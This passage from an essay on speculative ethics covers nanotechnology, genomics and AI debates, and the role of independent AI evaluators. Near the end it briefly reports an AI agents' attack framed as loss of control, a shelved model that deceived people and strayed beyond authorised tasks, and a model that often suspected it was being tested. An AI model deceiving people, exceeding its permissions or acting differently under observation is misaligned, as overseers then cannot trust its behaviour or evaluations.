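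Early work can even do harm, in which case the share averted is negative. Hansson describes how hard it is to withdraw a precaution. In the early 1980s many countries banned men who have sex with men from giving blood for life, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when he wrote in 2020. HIV was a real danger, but a precaution against an imagined one could last as long without ever protecting anyone.

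Ethicists should also apply the formula to the next piece of work, not to a topic as a whole. The first careful paper on a remote danger may show whether there is anything to worry about, but the hundredth will probably add little. So Roache could be right that ethicists should consider remote dangers, and Nordmann and Rip could also be right that by 2009 nanoethicists had written too much about them.

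### Speculation that is not about the future

Some speculative work does not prevent harm and is not meant to. Hansson distinguishes moral theory, which looks for general principles, from applied ethics, which is supposed to help people such as doctors and engineers. In moral theory, he considers an example relevant if the theory is meant to cover it. A theory of personal identity has to account for minds copied or uploaded to a computer if it is meant to cover every conceivable conscious being, but not if it covers only the kinds of creatures we know. Hansson complains that philosophers usually assume the unlimited scope without defending it. In applied ethics, he thinks unrealistic examples do harm whenever they distract people from urgent problems.

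Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, makes a similar distinction, using the example of a pill that perfectly and safely removes fatigue. Asking whether a surgeon should have to take it can teach us something about professional duties, but not what a college of surgeons should say about modafinil, an existing drug that has side effects and does not work equally well for everyone. In her view, the more features of a technology an ethicist has to imagine, the more they should keep to theoretical conclusions.

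In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, Diane Michelfelder (2011) also defends speculation in applied ethics, replying directly to Nordmann and Rip. Michelfelder uses the history of environmental ethics and examples from computing to argue that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and let people ask questions that nobody otherwise would. Speculation can have these benefits even if the imagined technology never arrives.

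Johnson and Romanis (2023) give an example in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*. Artificial placentas cannot yet replace pregnancy, but several writers have imagined them in today's hospitals and asked who would be pressured to use them. One imagines white women choosing which risks to take while doctors coerce black women into having a fetus grow outside the body. Such writing is about present inequality in maternity care, so it does not take time from present issues, and the second premise of the opportunity-cost argument fails for this kind of work. It is less clear whether the work is a good use of time. Other scholars had already documented these inequalities, and Johnson and Romanis mainly claim that the imagined technology magnifies them. A study of actual maternity wards might persuade more hospitals.

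### The distraction claim about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* quotes the letter's warnings about propaganda and lost jobs, but also about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Critics soon replied that concern about future or extreme AI risks takes attention from harms AI does now, which is in effect Nordmann and Rip's argument.

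The letter had cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four described the harms as "real and present" and as the result of what people and corporations do. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that these were overshadowed by fearmongering that "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Sarah Myers West said in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training* that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". According to Techdirt, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted the long-term concerns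 as valid but said that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention.

These critics worried about different things: public debate, regulators' work and, in Narayanan's case, the tactics of people who raise the alarm. Evidence about one of these concerns does not settle the others.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the claim into parts, taking existential risk to mean human extinction. Critics say that talk of this risk has raised investment in AI, let technology executives dominate policy debates, helped companies steer discussion towards the future, and led politicians to legislate for future systems. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. They find the claim largely unsupported. For example, they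 attribute the rise in investment more to ChatGPT than to warnings of extinction. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data might not reduce existential risk. Uuk works for the institute that published the letter, which is a reason to examine their evidence closely.

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on legislation is mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But the next year he signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so the veto is no longer evidence that politicians avoid the subject. Within weeks he also signed a law on companion chatbots, which suggests that a legislature can deal with both kinds of risk in one session. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's AI Safety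 Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk, but they think this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming before local air pollution.

The best data concern the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious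 it would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group of the third study considered more likely than existential ones. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found a small, statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction.

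This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) goes too far in taking it as proof that the whole distraction claim is false. The participants rated each risk separately, just after reading, so they could worry more about everything at once. An ethicist who spends a day on extinction cannot spend that day on facial recognition, and a regulator with ten inspectors faces the same limit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

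Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on about a thousand people and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme, while jobs and children did best. Campaigners who lead with extinction may therefore lose people they could have won over with a more immediate concern.

The evidence on funding is fragmentary. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction were widely reported. This does not look like a diversion of money away from present harms, but one donor's grants cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. A proper test would follow the same researchers and funders over several years and record what they dropped when they took up extreme risks. Many who work on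 such risks are computer scientists or philosophers who might never have studied discrimination in housing, so their move into the subject would have taken little away from the study of present harms.

Anyone who calls an issue a distraction also assumes that it matters less. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If 5 per cent replaces 1 per cent in the second row of the table, the speculative issue is worth 50, five times as much as the present one. A critic who thinks the true figure is a hundred times smaller gets 0.5. The critic and someone who accepts the 5 per cent figure will disagree about whether extinction is a distraction until they agree on how likely it is, even if they have good measurements of where attention goes.

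Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was both a present harm of the kind regulators are supposed to deal with and an example of the loss of control that the 2023 letter warned about.

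## Recurring arguments about new technology and how to check its promises

Arguments about AI in 2026 often repeat arguments about nanotechnology, which repeated earlier ones about biotechnology. Swierstra and Rip's 2007 paper is about this repetition. They noticed that reports from organised public discussions of nanotechnology could have been about almost any new technology. They concluded that there might be no ethics specific to nanotechnology, but that there was a common stock of moral arguments about new and emerging science and technology, which they called NEST-ethics. Critics concluded instead that the discussions were pointless.

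One of their examples is an argument in which almost nothing is specific to nanotechnology. In December 2004, Philip Bond, an under-secretary at the US Department of Commerce, said it would be unethical to try to halt nanotechnology because it could feed the hungry and let the blind see and the deaf hear.

### How technology turns habits into questions

Drawing on the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, Swierstra and Rip argue that morality consists mostly of routines that people follow without noticing. It never occurs to normal people to kill an annoying colleague, for example, so they don't have to decide that it would be wrong. Swierstra and Rip call morality in this sense "'cold' ethics". People notice a routine only when somebody breaks it, when it clashes with another routine, or when it gives no good answer to a new problem. Once they start to discuss it, they are doing ethics, or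 "'hot' morality".

New technology often raises questions about identity and values. Nightclubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam let regular visitors have a chip implanted under the skin, which identified them and let them pay for drinks. This raised the question of what sort of identity people want to construct for themselves with a company's help. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, calls effects on values and relationships "soft" impacts, and effects such as a drug damaging people's health "hard" impacts. Dutch religious authorities warned that the contraceptive pill would change sexual morals. The pill did contribute to such a change, but most people no longer regard that change as corruption.

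Swierstra also says that 99 per cent of public attention to nanotechnology went to toxicity and the environment. The figure is surely rhetorical, but it suggests that the public paid little attention to the thought-reading implants philosophers were writing about.

### Arguments about technology in general

Swierstra and Rip use "trope" for a recurring argument that people expect to carry special force, and "pattern" for a set of arguments that provoke one another. Some tropes and patterns concern technology in general, so people can use them before they know much about a particular device.

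The most familiar argument about new technology is that it cannot be stopped. Swierstra and Rip remark that promoters who compare it to a train forget that a train needs tracks that people have laid. Promoters usually present competition as the driving force, arguing that if we don't build it, our competitors will. Among themselves, they sound less fatalistic. In 2003 Vicki Colvin told Congress that the public tends to move from "wow" to "yuck" over new technologies, but that promoters of nanotechnology could learn from the mistakes made with biotechnology. Critics also often see technology as an independent force. One focus group member said of nanotechnology, "It'll get out of the cage I'm sure."

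Swierstra and Rip think both sides overlook how firms and governments shape a technology. People can influence a technology most early on, before investments and rules become hard to change, although they also know least about it then. This is a reason to begin ethical debate early, whether or not any particular forecast comes true.

Another pattern begins when promoters call a technology revolutionary to win money and allies. Critics accept this claim and point out that nobody can know the effects of something so new. Promoters then reply that the technology is not new after all, since soot has always contained nanoparticles, twins are natural clones, and education is already a form of human enhancement. Critics can use the same comparisons to argue that if we worry about nanotubes, perhaps we should also worry about the fine dust from exhausts, which we have long accepted.

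People also argue about whether technology will change morality. Promoters say that the public will get used to an innovation, as it did to IVF. Dutch legislators allowed for this in their Embryo Act, which banned creating embryos for research but required a review after five years, in case moral views had shifted. Opponents reply that getting used to something may be a form of corruption. Hardly anyone would deny a paralysed patient an implant that lets them communicate, but the same technology might later serve manipulation or mere pleasure.

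### From promises to manageable risks

Debates about a particular technology usually start with its consequences. Scientists promise benefits, and critics can contest a promise by asking three questions:

1. Is it plausible?
2. Do the benefits exceed the costs?
3. Are the promised benefits really benefits?

Swierstra and Rip illustrate the question of plausibility with a brain chip that would teach its owner French. Sceptics in 2007 could cite the comical output of translation software as evidence of how complex language is. There is still no such chip, so the sceptics were right, but translation software has since become very good and no longer supports their argument. Swierstra and Rip's example of a disputed benefit is the cochlear implant. Its makers promised to let deaf people hear, but the deaf community, which has its own language and culture, questioned whether this was an improvement.

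Critics who think that consequences are not all that matters appeal to rights, justice or the good life, and each appeal meets stock replies. When someone invokes a right, others may reply that another principle matters more, that the right does not apply, or that it supports the opposite conclusion. For example, freedom of choice seems to permit parents to enhance their children, but also to forbid it if other parents then have to follow suit. When critics fear that only the rich will gain, promoters reply that the benefits will trickle down. Promoters usually treat objections about the good life, such as the objection that humans should not play God, as private beliefs that have no place in a public decision, rather than refuting them.

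The debate then tends to return to consequences, now narrowed to risks that experts can measure. When the ETC Group proposed a moratorium on nanoparticles in 2003, opponents disputed its right to speak at all. A 2004 report from the reinsurance company Swiss Re helped make the risks a respectable subject. Research funding followed, and government agencies looked for ways to regulate. Meanwhile, people paid less attention to whether anyone needed products containing nanoparticles.

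Swierstra and Rip support this sequence with examples but do not count how often debates follow it. Ethicists who later applied the scheme to tissue engineering found mostly arguments about consequences and only occasional ones about justice. This fits their account but shows little about the order in which arguments appear.

Swierstra and Rip do not expect better discussion to produce agreement. The small size that makes nanoparticles useful can also make them dangerous, and discussion cannot remove that conflict. Swierstra and Rip therefore compare the debate to an arena, where some win and others lose, rather than to the Athenian agora, where citizens supposedly decided by argument alone. But contestants in a democracy need legitimacy, so they have to argue as if they were in the agora. People can learn from this struggle even if it ends only in a temporary compromise.

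Technology that acts on its own also raises a problem of responsibility. Swierstra and Rip consider a device inside the body that diagnoses a disease and treats it without waiting for a doctor. If the device caused harm, it would be unclear who should answer for it. When researchers at Philips were asked how new diagnostic tools would change people's responsibilities, they replied that "others should look into it", but the design may already have fixed those responsibilities by the time others do.

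### How far this defends speculative ethics

The 2007 paper gives a limited defence of speculative ethics. Long before a technology exists, an ethicist can study promises and fears about it as things people say for a purpose, without believing that they will come true. Nordmann's complaint about dropping the "if" does not apply to such work. But this work gives little help to someone who has to decide whether to prepare for a particular future. A familiar argument can still be correct, since competitors sometimes will build what one firm declines to build.

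Swierstra and Rip also doubted that tests of promises would be conclusive, because they expected each side to use them against the other. Rip nevertheless joined Nordmann two years later in calling for reality checks. The two positions are compatible if a check can be useful without ending the argument. Checks are needed because researchers compete for money, and a researcher who promises only what is reasonable may not get enough to achieve even that.

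Philip Brey, a philosopher at Twente, raises a different objection in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012). He criticises scenarios built with NEST-ethics because they predict which moral controversies will arise rather than which ought to. The public may never notice a serious problem if the technology is too opaque, and it may argue fiercely over a misunderstanding.

### The patient of 2010

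The three questions are easiest to try on a promise whose date has passed. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999), Francis Collins, then head of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, imagined a medical appointment in 2010. The patient, John, is a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father died at 48. He takes 15 genetic tests for preventable illnesses and declines 10 for illnesses that doctors cannot prevent. He learns that his lifetime risk of coronary artery disease is 70 per cent, two and a half times the average. Drugs chosen to suit his genes bring that risk down to normal, and he gives up smoking after learning that he has a sixfold risk of lung cancer.

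King and colleagues point out that this forecast for 2010 was false. Common genetic variants predicted little about individual patients. Early on, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had called the scenario optimistic and noted how little was being invested in the studies needed to achieve it. Collins and McKusick (2001), in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, nevertheless expected genetic prediction to become mainstream "in the next decade or so".

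Even Collins's own lecture contained reasons for doubt. He called working out the genetics of common disorders such as diabetes and heart disease a "formidable task". He also described hereditary haemochromatosis, an iron disorder that seemed ideal for genetic testing because it is common, treatable and usually caused by a single mutation. Yet the test could not show which carriers would become seriously ill. Some of the genes in John's results were still hypothetical, so it was bold to expect 15 useful tests within eleven years.

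Part of the vision had come true by 2026, when doctors could calculate polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Schunkert, Li and Trenkwalder (2026), in *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores in cardiovascular disorders*, report that people in the top tenth of scores are twice as likely as average to have coronary disease. John's relative risk of 2.5 was therefore realistic, but his absolute risk of 70 per cent was too high, because it implies an average of 28 per cent. Schunkert and colleagues put a man's average lifetime risk at about 12 per cent, and think that a score might move the estimate to anywhere between 5 and 40 per cent.

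They also write that guidelines do not yet use these scores, but this is no longer true in the United States. According to epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026), the new guideline there lists polygenic risk among the factors to consider when a patient's risk is borderline. The risk calculator that the guideline recommends starts at age 30, so John would be too young for it.

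It is less clear that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Nöthen and Schumacher (2026) note in *Polygenic risk scores* that adding a score to clinical measures often improves prediction only moderately, and that different scores can place the same person at very different levels of risk. Few randomised trials have compared decisions based on the scores with ordinary care. Researchers are still testing Collins's assumption that people change their behaviour when they learn about their genetic risk. In one trial, researchers will give 300 people aged 18 to 55 with high blood pressure their scores and see whether they then live more healthily.

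Genetic testing may also have been of little benefit to John. Without it, a doctor in 1999 could already have told a smoker with high cholesterol and a father who died at 48 to stop smoking.

The Human Genome Project set aside 5 per cent of its research budget for ethical, legal and social questions. King and colleagues think this helped people draw up suitable guidelines and laws, even though the forecast dates were wrong. In 2008, two years before John's imaginary appointment, Congress banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers.

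### Choosing which futures to study

Brey describes two ways of studying an emerging technology. Ethicists can confine themselves to features that almost every version will have, such as the radioactive waste from nuclear power, or they can forecast particular devices and uses. Brey prefers forecasting because it reveals more issues. In his method, engineers explain the technology, and ethicists use existing forecasts and panels of experts to identify what devices might result and how people might use them. Ethicists then compare the results with a checklist of values, look for problems the list misses, and judge how serious and how likely each problem is.

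Collins's lecture is a warning about the forecasting step, because few people in 1999 knew more about the subject than he did. Brey wants historians, sociologists and marketing experts on the panel as well as engineers, which might have helped. Any predictive test would raise the problem of genetic discrimination, whether or not John's treatment worked, and legislators dealt with that problem in time. This suggests giving general features more weight than Brey does, at least when a forecast reaches a decade ahead.

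Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology as long as philosophers make clear how much anyone knows about that future and do not call the result applied ethics. In what he calls "explorative philosophy", philosophers examine how reliable the claims are, what the visions mean, and how they bear on our understanding of human beings. For example, a philosopher could explore what uploading a mind would mean, but should not offer the conclusions to a hospital as guidance.

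Brey's method is more useful to an official deciding what to regulate, and Grunwald's conditions keep that official from mistaking a guess for a finding. But Grunwald needs a rule for moving a subject into applied ethics as the evidence improves. Human-level AI would have been a subject for exploration in 2010, but by 2026 governments were making policy for it. It would be sensible to combine the two approaches by asking Grunwald's question about knowledge first, then applying Brey's full method only to forecasts that pass.

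### The same arguments about AI

AI developers now openly use the argument from competition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He gave the reason in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026): "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." The evidence partly supports him. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, only about three months behind the best closed ones.

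That shows only that one company cannot stop AI by itself. Others may still be able to slow it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind that model, expects the time between its major releases to double if American rules cut off its access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Governments can evidently slow some AI development.

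People sometimes also call the same technology both revolutionary and ordinary. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use. He compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", yet called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The same month, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made the argument from habituation in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes".

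Swierstra and Rip mostly assign promises to promoters and warnings to critics, but AI developers make both. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios about a possible future in which "cancer is cured" and a fifth of people have no jobs. Such warnings invite the suspicion Nordmann and Rip had of nanotechnology's promoters, that alarm makes a product seem more powerful. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, went further in October 2025 and accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

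A warning that hurts the developer's business is harder to dismiss as advertising. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI lost a launch in a highly competitive market, though it released a successor in November. The content of the warning also matters, because saying that a model could replace half an office makes it sound capable, whereas customers have no reason to want one that deceives them. The charge of advertising is therefore plausible for some warnings about AI's power but weak for this one. The developer's motive doesn't show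 whether the warning is true in either case.

### Evaluations as reality checks

AI now has the independent evaluators that nanotechnology lacked, and some of them work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The companies still decide whom to admit, but these arrangements provide much of what Nordmann and Rip wanted.

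Evaluators mostly address plausibility, and they can correct sceptics as well as enthusiasts, as METR's measurements of AI's progress on long tasks have done. Their tests reveal less about reliability. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave AI models questions that people find easy. The five best models answered at least 96 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Tests of behaviour can also mislead, because a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be being tested in 96 per cent of cases.

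High scores also do not guarantee benefits. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

No capability test addresses whether a supposed benefit is really a benefit. Education Week (September 2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, reports that New York City banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its pupils. Everyone involved knows that AI can write a school essay, but they disagree about whether a child is better off when it does.
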